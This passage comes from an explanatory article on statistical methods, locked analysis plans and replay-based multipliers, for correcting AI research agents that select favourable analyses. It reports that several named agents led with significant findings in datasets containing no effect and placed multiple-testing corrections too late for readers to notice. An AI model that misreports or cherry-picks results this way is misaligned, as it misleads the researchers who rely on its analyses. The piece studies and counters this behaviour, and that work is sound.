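Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It nearly always declined to lead with the most significant result and chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result was favourable. Yet the same model had reported significant findings in 74% of the datasets with no effect, so an agent's good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

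Both applications also fit the theory less well than the simulations did. The agent simulations used subsamples of a tenth of the data, while the applications used more than a third (16 of 46 countries in the immigration study and 150 of 410 restaurants in the restaurant study). The copies may therefore have kept more of what attracted the agent in the first place.

### Why agents can't simply correct themselves

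Agents often adjust their own p-values for the number of tests they ran. The table covers the reports that led with a significant finding even though the simulated dataset contained no effect.

| Agent | Tests the agent counted (median) | Reports that corrected the finding | Reports that gave the corrected value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% |
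| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Most of these corrections appeared too late in the report to help a hurried reader. The agents never returned the corrected p-value as their headline result.

Moving the correction to the first line would not fully solve the problem, because an agent counts only the tests it happened to run on this dataset, and with other data it would have run others. A Bonferroni correction is valid if someone fixes the list of tests beforehand and the list includes everything the agent might report. In the restaurant study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests. When it ran on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of those runs it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26.

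A long list can also make the correction too severe for a reasonable result. A Bonferroni correction for 26 tests raised Sol's p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replays gave 0.053. Bonferroni multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which is close to the right penalty for an agent that always reports the smallest p-value. Sol's choice depended much less on the results, so the appropriate multiplier was about 2.

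Gunsilius and colleagues measured this loss on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect. Sol's own corrections left 30 of the 49 findings significant, while a correction based on how Sol behaved on fresh datasets with no effect left 39. Researchers don't have such datasets for a real study, so the replay method might not do quite as well. Sol also corrected inconsistently. It reported the same analysis in all 49 runs, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine.

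### Choosing between a lock and a replay

| | Locked plan | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Before anyone sees the data | After the analysis, if the same agent and prompt are still available |
| Freedom to explore | None within the planned test | Wide, although rare choices cannot be corrected |
| Extra computing | Almost none | 240 to 3,000 further runs of the agent per result in the tests above |
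| What must hold | The plan is complete, the data were unseen, and every plan is reported | The prompt did not depend on the data, and the agent's selection is stable |
| If a user reruns the agent and picks a result | Fails, unless a registry counts the plans | Fails, unless someone counts the runs |

Both methods need a statistical test that would be valid if the analyst had chosen it in advance, and neither fixes a badly designed test.

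The replay method's other assumptions are harder to check. One is that selection is stable, meaning that λ is about the same in the subsamples as in the full data, or at least no smaller. This can fail if the agent follows a modest pattern in the full dataset that disappears in a subsample a tenth of the size. Running more replays gives a more precise estimate of the subsample multiplier but does not fix this mismatch. The method also requires independent units to sample from, so it does not yet cover time series or spatial data. If states set the minimum wage, the economist would have to sample whole states, and a tenth of 50 states is only five.

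The correction also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the results. If the economist dislikes the answer, rewords the request and tries again, replaying the final run captures only the agent's selection, not her own. A similar problem arises if the model learned the published result in training. It might choose the famous analysis on every subsample, which would make λ equal to 1, even though other researchers originally picked that analysis because it worked in the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues checked for this by repeating Sonnet's restaurant analysis with disguised data, and λ barely changed.

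The cost comes mostly from the agent, because running the finished code takes almost no time by comparison. If each replay cost $0.80 to $1.50, as a run of HLER does, 3,000 replays would cost $2,400 to $4,500. That is expensive for a routine regression but small compared with the cost of a large survey or clinical trial.

A lock seems better when the question is already clear, the data do not yet exist or someone else holds them, and a wrong answer would have serious consequences. It needs no assumption about how agents behave, and it makes the best use of the data if the researcher knows which outcome matters. A replay is more useful when an agent has already explored an existing dataset and nobody filed a plan. It can separate findings that depend heavily on selection from those worth testing on new data. It suits a completely open request such as "find me something interesting" less well,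 because the agent may never choose the same analysis twice.

### Using both

A locked analysis is the special case where λ equals 1. Gunsilius and colleagues confirmed this by telling an agent to report one named regression whatever the result. It did so in all 200 replays, and its p-value of 0.026 needed no correction. When they told the agent to switch to a stronger regression unless the named one gave a negative and significant result, λ rose to about 14 and the corrected p-value to 0.366, close to the exact answer of 0.350. The method therefore applies to any amount of freedom between a full plan and an open search.

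The economist could lock the search itself. Her plan would fix the prompt, the model version, the data the agent may use and the types of analysis it may consider, and leave the final choice of analysis to the agent. It should also fix the size of the subsamples and the number of replays, because a user could p-hack by varying them. For example, adding replays until the upper bound falls below 0.05 invalidates the bound. A registry would still have to count the runs.

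Replays could also help readers judge deviations. If an agent departs from its plan after seeing the data, its user could restart it from the same point on many subsamples and compare how often it makes the same change after favourable and unfavourable planned results. Similar rates would suggest that the agent was responding to a real fault in the plan. If it made the change mainly after unfavourable results, readers should treat the new result as exploratory. Gunsilius and colleagues did not test this use, and it would work only for changes the agent makes without its user's help.
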